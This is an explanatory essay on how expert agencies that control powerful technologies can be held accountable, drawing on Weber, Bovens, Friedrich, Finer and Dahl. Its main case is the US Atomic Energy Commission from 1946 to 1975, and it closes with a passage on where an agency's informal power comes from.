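# Holding expert agencies to account when they control powerful technologies

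## What an expert agency is and what it means to hold one to account

An expert agency is a public organisation, run by technical specialists, that builds, licenses or directs a technology under powers given by law or by the executive. In such agencies, engineers decide whether a nuclear reactor is safe to run, economists set interest rates, and cryptographers run the systems that intercept foreign communications. Their decisions affect millions of people, most of whom could not check the reasoning. Holding an expert agency to account means making its officials explain their decisions to somebody who can question them, judge their answers and act if they are unsatisfactory.

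Some expert agencies operate a technology themselves, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it ran the American nuclear weapons complex after the Second World War. Others license what private firms build. In the US, a utility that wants to operate a reactor needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Others plan a technology's growth. In France, the PEON commission, founded in 1955 and made up of engineers, officials and industrialists, advised ministers on how many reactors the country should build and of what type.

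Which checks work depends on the agency's job. An operator can hide a mistake inside its own plant. A licensing agency relies heavily on what applicants tell it. A planning body may own nothing an inspector could visit, and the cost of a bad plan can appear decades later in another organisation's accounts.

### Delegation and the information gap

Legislatures could make many of these decisions themselves but mostly choose not to, for three reasons. The first is expertise. A parliament can pass a law that reactors must be safe, but it cannot work out how thick the steel of a pressure vessel has to be, or rewrite the statute whenever metallurgists learn something new. The second is speed, since a reactor fault needs a response within hours and a bill takes months to pass. The third is commitment, where politicians delegate a policy to protect it from themselves. A government facing an election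 gains from cheap credit today and leaves the inflation to its successor, which is why many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates.

Delegation, the transfer of decisions from elected officials to an agency, does not have to end political supervision. An agency's overseer is whoever it answers to, such as a legislature, a minister, a court, an auditor or the public. The overseer can review a fast or highly technical decision afterwards without losing the benefits of delegation. Oversight is harder to reconcile with delegation meant to commit politicians to a policy, because a politician who can punish officials for an unpopular decision can usually get the policy reversed as well.

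Delegation always creates an information gap, the difference between what the agency knows about its work and what its overseer knows. Some of the gap comes from specialisation, since the agency's staff do the work every day and the overseer hears about it only occasionally. Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, published after the German sociologist's death in 1920, contains the classic argument that officials also widen the gap on purpose.

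Weber described the political master as a "dilettante" facing an "expert", whether the master was a parliament, an elected president, a king or a whole people voting by referendum. Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees abolishing serfdom, which they saw as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber even thought an absolute monarch was weaker against his officials than a constitutional king, because the king hears public criticism of the administration while the autocrat learns only what the administration reports to him. If he is right, a second source of information does much more to reduce the master's disadvantage than the power to give orders.

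Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need to conceal some things, but he complained that officials carry secrecy far beyond those needs because it shields them from criticism. Prussia's official statisticians, he wrote, generally published only figures that could not hurt the bureaucracy's plans. Officials also resist a parliament that hires its own experts or opens its own investigations, since parliament is weaker when it is badly informed. In a weapons or surveillance programme, an outsider can hardly tell whether information is withheld out of need or to avoid criticism, because it is classified the same way in both cases.

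Weber supported all this with illustrations rather than systematic evidence, and he did not conclude that experts always win. He argued that being indispensable does not by itself confer power, or slaves would have ruled the societies that lived on their labour. He also thought that private businesses know more than officials about their own line of work, because a firm loses money by its mistakes while an official statistician does not, and because secrets are safer in a company's books than in a government file. A licensing agency therefore knows more than the legislature but less than the firms it licenses. CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, is in much the same position towards the companies that build them.

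### The parts of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made his landholders render a count of what they possessed. Now rulers owe an account to the ruled, and people also use the word loosely to praise any well-run institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens proposed a more exact definition. He described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, or overseer. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

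Suppose a licensing agency lets a reactor keep running with a cracked pipe, and the pipe bursts. Somebody has to answer for it, but it is hard to decide who, because an inspector saw the crack, a supervisor signed the report, and a committee whose members have since retired set the standard for tolerable cracks. Bovens uses the established name for this, the problem of many hands. The overseer can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the acts of all (tolerable only in small bodies that decide jointly), or each official for his or her own part. The last option is the fairest, but it requires the most inside knowledge, which the overseer lacks.

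The agency will probably have to answer to several overseers at once. Bovens lists elected politicians, with voters and the press behind them; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and the interest groups and citizens the agency affects. They apply different standards. A court asks whether the agency followed the statute, an auditor may ask whether it spent its inspection budget sensibly, and fellow engineers ask whether anyone competent would have approved that pipe. An agency can satisfy one overseer and fail another, so it helps to settle early whether it is answering for money, procedure, legality or results.

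Officials then give the overseer information and, when something has gone wrong, reasons. The overseer questions them on whether the information is complete and the reasons are sound. Publishing inspection reports on a website gives an overseer material to work with, but it falls short of this exchange because nobody in particular has to read the reports and no official has to reply.

Last, the official may face a consequence, either formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as a reputation ruined by a televised hearing. One body may find the fault and another act on it. Audit offices, for example, mostly expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Some scholars would drop this element and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, distinguishes giving an account from merely supplying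 information. He seems clearly right about expert agencies, since specialists can out-talk a committee indefinitely if it can do nothing afterward.

This definition excludes control in advance, such as statutes, budgets and direct orders, because accountability comes after an agency acts. The two overlap in practice, since officials who expect to explain a decision tend to make it differently, but a legislature can write detailed rules and never ask how they were carried out. Good performance is also separate from accountability, since an agency might run its reactors for thirty years without an accident and without explaining itself to anybody. When the feared event is a rare disaster, such a record is weak evidence that the agency is careful, because a careless agency with moderate luck would have the same one.

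### Whether experts can hold each other responsible

In 1940 the political scientist Carl Friedrich argued, roughly, that insiders should judge officials' work because outsiders understand so little of it. He held that officials already make policy as well as carry it out, and that legislatures cannot follow technical work closely enough to direct it. In his view, officials stay responsible because of their professional standards and the judgement of colleagues able to assess them. He thought the public has no will at all on technicalities such as how to collect revenue, but wants the job done well.

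Herman Finer replied a year later in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, taking a position he called "radically different". He wrote that public servants must not decide their own course and that elected representatives must set it for them "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible". Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, credits the exchange with shaping government in much of the Western world ever since.

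The harshest recent reading of Friedrich, Turner's *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* (2023), traces his theory to an admiration for the Prussian civil service and to his defence, in the early 1930s, of rule by emergency decree in Germany. Friedrich had predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy with its professional civil service as the backbone. In 1937 he admitted that the Nazis had made him look a fool. Neither the failed forecast nor Friedrich's politics refutes his theory, but the failure fits Weber's observation that a trained bureaucracy works smoothly for whoever gains control of it. Turner also identifies a problem within the theory itself, which is that if citizens cannot follow officials' work, it is unclear how they would recognise that it had been done well.

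The information gap weakens Finer's position just as much, because a legislature cannot issue minute instructions about work it does not understand. Finer concedes much of this by asking only for what is "technically feasible". Under Bovens's definition, peer judgement can be real accountability, as when a medical tribunal questions a doctor and disciplines him, but an official's private sense of duty cannot, however sincere, because nobody else is involved. Friedrich's mechanism therefore needs peers who are outside the agency and can impose consequences on its staff. Secret programmes have few such peers, since most of the people qualified to judge the work are already doing it.

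*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how genetic engineering in the 1970s put both theories to something like a test. Biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford saw that splicing DNA from different organisms might have dangerous results, such as carrying antibiotic resistance into harmful bacteria. They called a voluntary halt to the research and drafted safety rules at a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Those rules became the core of federal guidelines in June 1976. On the evening the guidelines were released, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, convened a public hearing. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn while scientists explained their experiments to nonspecialists. The research faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. The city's ordinance of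 February 1977 went further than the federal guidelines by adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The first half of that story supports Friedrich, since the experts spotted the danger and stopped work before any legislature asked them to. Outsiders demanded the inspections, and they were able to learn enough to do so. But the laboratories were open, and the city they were in had the power to shut the work down. Outsiders had no such opportunity with American nuclear research after 1946, because the law treated whole categories of information as secret from the moment it was created.

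### Dahl's case against guardians

Friedrich and Finer disagreed about who can supervise technical work. The American political theorist Robert Dahl argued against the assumption that the important decisions are technical. He opposed guardianship, the idea, familiar from Plato, that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) took nuclear strategy as the hardest test of his argument, because no subject seems to offer a stronger case for leaving decisions to experts.

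Many choices about nuclear weapons are moral ones, such as whether a state may threaten a slaughter to prevent one, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing how missiles work does not give anyone special authority on these questions, and Dahl suspected that long professional exposure dulls the moral sense. Expert advice also rests on hunches about how the world behaves. When American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying on common sense warned of the consequences. The Soviet Union then did the same, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later proposed going back to single warheads.

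Dahl's most original point concerns risk. Suppose one strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war for ever but would kill nearly every American if it failed. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but its failure would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts might estimate the probabilities, although Dahl doubted that they could do so except vaguely. Even if they found war exactly four times as likely under the second strategy, making expected deaths equal, the choice would still depend on whether losing everyone is worse than a fourfold risk of losing a quarter, which science cannot settle. Dahl cited psychological experiments in which people reversed their choice between two public health programmes when the same outcomes were worded differently, and sophisticated respondents did so as often as naive ones.

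A defender of guardianship can answer that today's specialists are the wrong guardians, and that a state should train people who combine technical knowledge with moral understanding. Dahl replied that nobody has found a reliable way to select such people or to remove those who disappoint. A better defence is that Dahl showed only that experts are no wiser than the public about values and risk, not that the public is wise. Shaveko argues along these lines in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objecting that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others, and goes on to question universal suffrage. The premise that people differ in these ways is hard to deny, and it is a good reason to let specialists do the work and to listen to them closely. It is a much weaker reason to let them make the final decision, since somebody still has to decide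 who the competent people are.

Dahl did not condemn delegation, because the people can take delegated power back. Under guardianship, he argued, they have given it up for good, short of revolution. An expert agency is therefore compatible with his argument as long as the people can take back its powers. He had doubts about whether they could in practice, and wrote in 1953 that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" for atomic energy policy (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

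### Seven questions to ask of an agency

A designer or a critic can put these ideas to work on a particular agency by asking:

1. Who can remove the leaders? Dismissal is the bluntest consequence available. A rule that shields a director from political pressure may also shield him from having to give a proper account.
2. Who pays? A legislature that votes the budget each year can punish an agency without firing anyone. If the money comes from fees on the firms it licenses, the agency has a reason to keep those firms content.
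3. What else must the agency do? Officials with a duty to promote a technology as well as keep it safe can excuse failure at one task by pointing to the other.
4. Who can see its work? A legal right to documents is worth little without people who have the training, and in secret programmes the security clearance, to read them.
5. Who can challenge it? The challenger might be a court, a rival laboratory or the people living next to the plant, provided that officials have to respond.
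6. Who would notice failure? Everybody notices a blackout. Almost nobody notices that the yearly chance of a meltdown has doubled.
7. Who can end its mandate? A legislature may be free to repeal the agency's powers and still have no one else able to run the plants.

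## A full case: the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb project from the Army on 1 January 1947 and ran American nuclear technology for the next twenty-eight years. It built the country's nuclear weapons and owned the laboratories that designed them. After 1954 it also promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors that private companies built. The congressional committee that oversaw it was one of the most powerful and best informed in American history. The case suggests that good information is not enough to hold an agency to account, because the committee had the information and mostly used it to speed up the programme.

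### The 1946 Act

The War Department wrote the first bill. Its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, wanted experts to control atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. They proposed nine part-time commissioners, four of them military, who would serve indefinitely, and they limited the president's power to dismiss them. An administrator, possibly a serving officer, would run daily operations. Scientists who had worked on the bomb, among them Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, campaigned against the bill. They expected the administrator to dominate the commissioners, and the bill's prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches frightened many of their colleagues.

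Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put five full-time civilians in charge, on staggered five-year terms, and gave the government ownership of the production plants and of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. McMahon's draft allowed generous sharing of research, and one section was titled "Dissemination of Information". After news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring, Congress retitled the section "Control of Information". The new text made everything about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone thought of it until it was declassified.

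Congress had a real reason for secrecy, since a British physicist had passed information about the bomb project to Soviet agents. But the rule covered a whole subject instead of particular secrets, and the AEC largely decided what to release. Congress could hardly have chosen a worse arrangement for letting outsiders see an agency's work. The AEC's purpose also narrowed early. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had hoped to give priority to peaceful uses, but in March 1948 President Truman told him that the main job was to make weapons.

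### An overseer with every advantage

Congress meant to watch over the secrets through its own committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. According to the committee's handbook (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974), every bill dealing mainly with atomic energy had to go to the committee, which was the only joint committee that could recommend legislation. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, and the Defense Department had to do the same for nuclear matters. Many AEC decisions, such as agreements with foreign governments, took effect only after they had been before the committee for thirty to sixty days. From 1963, the committee also reviewed the AEC's entire budget before Congress could appropriate the money.

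Weber thought that officials overpower a parliament by keeping it ignorant. Congress was informed, and it sometimes overruled the AEC's officials, usually to demand more bombs or more reactors. McMahon and the committee's staff director, William Borden, pressed for a larger arsenal, and the pressure continued whichever party held the majority. When Lilienthal and the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed building a hydrogen bomb, Truman overruled them. Borden later wrote the letter that led to the hearing at which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, which gave other advisers a reason not to dissent. The committee's handbook lists the hydrogen bomb, the nuclear navy and the breeder reactor among the projects the committee "expedited and supported".

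Several things probably made the committee an ally of the AEC it oversaw. In 1974, seven of its eighteen members came from New Mexico, Washington, Tennessee, Idaho and Nevada, states that housed the AEC's major laboratories, plants and test sites. Some members also served for a long time. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price joined the committee at its founding and were still on it in 1974. Staff also moved from the committee to the AEC. Power Magazine recounts that James Ramey, the committee's executive director from 1956, became an AEC commissioner on President Kennedy's nomination and served until 1973.

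Secrecy made the attachment worse. The committee did much of its early work behind closed doors, so a member with doubts could not check them with outside scientists or take them to the voters. Other members of Congress could not easily tell whether the committee was doing its job. The law had narrowed the information gap between the AEC and the committee's eighteen members, but not the gap between the AEC and the other five hundred or so legislators. Congress tried to close that second gap only at the end. In November 1974, after the president had signed the Act that abolished the AEC, the agency told the White House budget office that it had no objection to a bill requiring the committee's members to report to their own chambers once a year.

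### Promoter and safety inspector

Private firms could not run reactors under the 1946 Act. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened technical data to industry, allowed commercial reactors, and directed the AEC to encourage them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to prestige. Officials saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. The 1954 Act also required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. The agency now had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to keep it safe, on top of its weapons work.

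AEC officials thought safety was important, because an accident could have destroyed the industry they were trying to create, but less urgent than creating it. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth. Licensing had two steps. A company could first get a construction permit with safety questions still open, provided it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could answer them later. By the time it applied for an operating licence, it had already paid to build the plant, and the AEC had strong reason to want the plant running.

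In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. In June, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, Clarence Cannon, goaded the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, by suggesting that the companies never meant to build it. Strauss replied that they were breaking ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

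The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's doubts at a different committee's budget hearings. This was how the Joint Committee, which had a legal right to know everything, learned of a serious safety warning. When it asked for the report, the AEC offered a copy on condition that the committee keep it confidential. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy at all. On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though little radioactivity escaped.

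The Joint Committee was furious and exercised oversight, which it rarely did. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, wrote three reforms into law in 1957: a statutory basis for the safeguards panel, publication of the panel's reports on licensing cases, and public hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill that it badly wanted. His staff also considered separating safety regulation from promotion, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The committee still wanted reactors built quickly. While Holifield was accusing Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner", he was also sponsoring a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants at "the maximum possible rate", which Congress narrowly rejected.

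### What the Commission withheld

Some of the AEC's secrets concerned experiments on human beings rather than the design of bombs. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the agency's Oak Ridge office that staff should release no papers on such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and should classify those papers as secret. The AEC continued to sponsor such experiments, including a 1953 study in which doctors at a Detroit hospital gave radioactive iodine to 65 newborn babies, some of them premature. Most of the records stayed out of public view until the 1990s. Haywood's memorandum is unusually good evidence of the self-protecting secrecy that Weber described, because it records the motive.

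In 1949 the AEC deliberately released radioactive iodine and xenon from its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, contaminating about 500,000 acres that included three small towns. It also failed to protect the men who mined its uranium. From 1947 to 1966 it was the only legal buyer of American uranium ore, yet it said it had no duty to regulate safety in mines it did not own. A federal inquiry concluded in 1995 that the government had neither required ventilation, which would have reduced the hazard, nor adequately warned the miners. Because lung cancer takes years to appear, the failure could be ignored while it was happening.

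Weapons tests were harder to hide because the fallout landed on people and livestock. After tests in Nevada in the spring of 1953, ranchers in the region lost several thousand sheep, and the AEC denied that radiation was to blame. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case, Sherman Christensen, found that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court reversed him. The scientific dispute was more honest than the litigation. Walker and Wellock describe experts whose sharp disagreements about the danger revealed how little anyone knew about low doses of radiation. The public still had an obvious reason to distrust the AEC's reassurances, because the agency was also conducting the tests.

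The AEC itself published its most alarming document. Utilities and reactor makers would not go ahead without insurance, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. To inform Congress, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from the worst possible accident. WASH-740, the resulting study of March 1957, put the upper limit at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, and judged such an accident extremely unlikely. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of government cover, a figure that Walker and Wellock say Anderson chose "rather arbitrarily". This brought the total to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the study's upper limit for property damage.

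By 1964 the insurance law was approaching renewal and utilities wanted far larger reactors, so the AEC had Brookhaven repeat its 1957 accident study. The new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. The AEC decided not to publish the results. In 1965 it told the Joint Committee in general terms that the consequences might be worse than the 1957 study had estimated, and the working papers came out only in 1973. An estimate of a disaster's size is one of the few warnings the public can get before it happens. In 1971 critics who wanted to know what an accident at a large modern reactor might do had to scale up the 1957 study themselves. They calculated that a cloud from a bad accident could kill people up to 75 miles downwind.

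### The dispute over radiation limits

The first damaging challenge to the AEC's safety rules came from John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the AEC funded. They attacked its limits on public radiation exposure, which it had taken from a private committee of experts. The limits were 0.5 rem a year for any one member of the public and an average of 0.17 rem for the whole population. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of biological effect. In the autumn of 1969 Gofman and Tamplin announced that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received the permitted average dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Gofman called the existing rules "legalized murder", and the two men asked for a limit ten times lower, then for no radioactive releases at all.

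The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the known effects of high doses, and that the whole population could not possibly receive the dose allowed at a power station's fence. The second objection was strong. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of what the rules permitted in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases. Even if everybody received 3 per cent of the permitted dose, the original estimate would fall from 17,000 cancers to about 500, and hardly anyone lived at the fence. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC about the actual danger.

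Yet Gofman and Tamplin had asked a fair question about the limit itself. If plants could easily stay below 3 per cent of it, there was little reason to allow thirty times as much. Minnesota had already acted on that reasoning in May 1969, when it held one new plant to about 3 per cent of the federal limit. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that cut permissible releases by a factor of about a hundred. The change probably did little for safety, because releases were already low, and won the AEC little credit, because critics doubted that it would enforce the objectives. Defending the old limit for two years and then abandoning it under pressure also gave people little reason to believe that the limit had been right.

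### The cooling hearings

The second challenge concerned a much larger danger, a reactor meltdown. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after the chain reaction stops. If a main pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can begin to melt within minutes unless an emergency system floods it with more water. In the small early plants, engineers relied on the containment building around the reactor to confine any accident. In October 1967, an AEC task force concluded that a melted core in the much larger reactors then on order might break through that building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at anything close to full size.

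In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let its water escape and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break as the original water. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real emergency systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the computer programs engineers used to show that those systems would work.

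According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to settle the matter quietly and for a time kept the results even from the Joint Committee. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor, and utilities were complaining about slow licensing. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* gives a more complicated account of what those criteria required.

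The text of *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) dates from the mid-1970s and openly sides with the AEC's critics. It describes criteria that every reactor in operation or up for licensing could already meet, but Walker and Wellock think some plants would have had to run at lower power.

None of the critics who took the case forward was a reactor engineer. Dan Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, had noticed an official announcement giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on a reactor near Boston. He began working with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT. The physicist Henry Kendall became its leading technical voice on the subject. In November 1971 the critics visited Oak Ridge, the AEC's laboratory in Tennessee, and were surprised to find that its safety experts broadly agreed with them. When the board hearing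 a licence application for a reactor near New York also questioned the criteria, the AEC moved the whole issue to a single national hearing. It opened in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The AEC refused to let the challengers subpoena documents or witnesses, but under threat of a lawsuit it released many internal memoranda, which did much to weaken its case. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed the performance of safety systems, had warned in writing before the criteria came out that nobody understood emergency cooling well enough to rely on it when licensing reactors. One member of the task force that wrote the criteria admitted at the hearing that he could not support them. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with him but conceded under questioning that the dissenter understood the disputed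 point better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, said that many colleagues shared his doubts, and when asked to prove it, he read 28 names from a list into the record.

Much of the testimony concerned Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development and controlled the budgets of both the breeder and safety research. The journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that between 1965 and 1968, $12 million of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research, or 8.5 per cent, went to other purposes or remained unspent. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his staff remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw more or less accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as keeping speculation out of reports. He then could not name any document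 he had consulted for his own written testimony.

These engineers were the kind of experts Friedrich described. They had professional standards and the knowledge to judge the criteria, and they had reached a judgement. But Shaw, whose programme they doubted, also funded their research, and speaking up was risky. Rosen lost his post in the month the hearings opened and Haire lost his after testifying, although the AEC's side denied that Haire's move was a reprisal. Kendall said of the Oak Ridge experts that the trouble was not ignorance, "it is that they are not heard". He and Ford could challenge the AEC without knowing more than it did, because they knew enough physics to ask the right questions and Shaw had no power over their jobs.

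The hearing worked remarkably well at making officials explain themselves, but much less well at reaching a judgement, because the AEC had appointed the hearing board and its commissioners kept the final decision. In the autumn of 1972, before all the testimony had been heard, the commissioners told local boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. The final rule of 28 December 1973 was slightly stricter than the interim one, although most manufacturers had asked for a weaker rule. Kendall had dismissed the changes as largely "cosmetic" when the AEC's staff proposed them, while Walker and Wellock call them small but important. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down to a trickle, and about half of the reactor's core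 melted. The AEC and the industry had paid little attention to accidents of that kind.

### How the arrangement came apart

For most of its life the AEC dealt with one congressional committee, which shared its goals. By the early 1970s its opponents had found other places to challenge it. Kansas officials and members of Congress fought its plan to bury radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, and in 1972 it had to give up the site after the state's geologist and others raised doubts that proved sound. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal court rebuked the AEC for evading a new environmental law. Ford and Kendall took their evidence to the press, television and the California legislature.

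Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, use civilian nuclear power as their fullest example of how arrangements between government and industry collapse. They argue that officials and an industry with shared interests build institutions that protect a policy for decades while the public is enthusiastic or indifferent. When the technology's public image changes and opponents find a more sympathetic committee, court or state government, the arrangement can collapse quickly. To trace attention and tone over time, they coded entries from an index of magazine articles and from the *New York Times*. They combined these with an index of congressional documents, a directory of associations, stock indices and data on regulation. The blog post *Subsystem collapse* quotes them defining that term as changes that let interests unfriendly to the industry "intrude in the policy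 process in critical ways".

Despite the Joint Committee's monopoly over bills, rival committees could still hold hearings on its subjects. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, explain that strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, but committees have much more freedom to hold hearings that consider no bill. An ambitious committee can use such hearings to move into another's territory.

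The theory fits the AEC's last years well, with two reservations. First, counts of articles and hearings measure attention, which may or may not make a reactor safer. Second, politics was only one cause of the industry's decline, since reactor orders fell sharply after 1973 as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose.

A senior AEC official finally faced a serious consequence in 1973. The year before, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, a Joint Committee member with Oak Ridge in his state, had tried to take safety research away from Shaw, but the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, and the committee's senior members protected him. Schlesinger's successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw in May 1973 and obtained his resignation a few weeks later. Shaw could have been removed earlier, but nobody did it until a newcomer with no stake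 in the breeder became chairman.

Congress abolished the AEC the following year, and safety was only part of the reason. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster, so critics and supporters of nuclear power could both vote for a split. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons work. The Joint Committee lost most of its civilian responsibilities to other committees and ceased to exist in August 1977. Congress could end the AEC's mandate because successors could inherit its staff and laboratories, but this also made the change smaller than it looked, since the weapons complex continued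 under a new agency.

### The case for the Commission

The AEC's defenders can first point out that the 1946 Act put civilians in control of the most destructive weapon ever made. The War Department's 1945 plan, which had a good chance of passing, would have given military officers seats on the commission and perhaps day-to-day command of the laboratories. Civilian control was a substantial achievement, though the military was still the commission's main customer.

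The technical record is impressive too. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, a government pamphlet, credits the agency with a fleet of nuclear submarines and surface ships, wide medical and industrial uses of nuclear science, and the creation of a nuclear power industry. In 1967 utilities ordered 31 reactors, which made up nearly half of the generating capacity they bought that year. Walker and Wellock add that the regulatory staff often imposed requirements over the industry's protests and made cautious assumptions when assessing designs, even though it was badly overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. Walker and Wellock wrote for the agency that inherited this staff, which is a reason for some caution about their praise, but they are hard on the AEC elsewhere.

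None of this required the AEC to hide the Brookhaven update or to let the head of the breeder programme control safety research. The better defence is that the country may well have had too few reactor specialists in 1957 to fill a separate safety agency, as Anderson's staff argued. That argument was much weaker ten years later, when utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, and the Joint Committee was better placed than anyone to see that.

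## Finding out where an agency's power comes from

Milton Shaw had power over what the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors could write about reactor safety because he controlled their research budget, though no statute gave him that power. An agency's founding law lists its formal powers, but anyone who wants to hold the agency to account also needs to know why politicians hesitate to oppose it.

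An agency's formal powers can be a poor guide to its actual power. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) compares three US government departments between the Civil War and the late 1920s. The Interior Department managed vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in veterans' pensions, yet it rarely got its own way. The Interstate Commerce Commission, an independent railway regulator, did no better. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railways' assets, expecting the job to take ten years, but the first crude estimates did not arrive until 1933. The Department of Agriculture was among the smallest in the government, but in 1905 it took over the national forests from Interior, two years after House Speaker Joseph Cannon had called Agriculture's forestry bureau a "cheat and a fraud".

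An agency can draw this kind of informal power from its reputation, its allies, its own money and contracts, or being the only body able to do the job.

### Reputation

Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians defer to them, even though the politicians would prefer something else. He thinks agencies earn this freedom. Capable officials start a small programme that works, and the agency becomes known for a service that nobody else provides. It also gains supporters who have little in common, so a politician who attacks it offends people in both parties. The agency needs the unique service as well as the varied supporters, because politicians can bypass an agency if somebody else offers the same service, and they can bully one that depends on a single party or industry.

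The US Post Office is one of his main cases. In the early 1890s Congress balked at plans for new postal services because the department was running a large deficit. Officials cut the deficit and built ties with farmers, businesses, moral reformers and the press. In 1910 they won a system of savings banks in post offices, despite opposition from bankers' associations. Two years later Congress approved a parcel service and gave the postmaster general unprecedented freedom to set its prices.

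The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of a similar campaign. Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, spent twenty years pressing for a national food and drug law. More than a hundred organisations eventually backed him, from the American Medical Association to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, and he and his colleagues wrote the Act that Congress passed in 1906. The FDA's reputation rose again in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress gave the agency more power by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) covers the FDA's later history.

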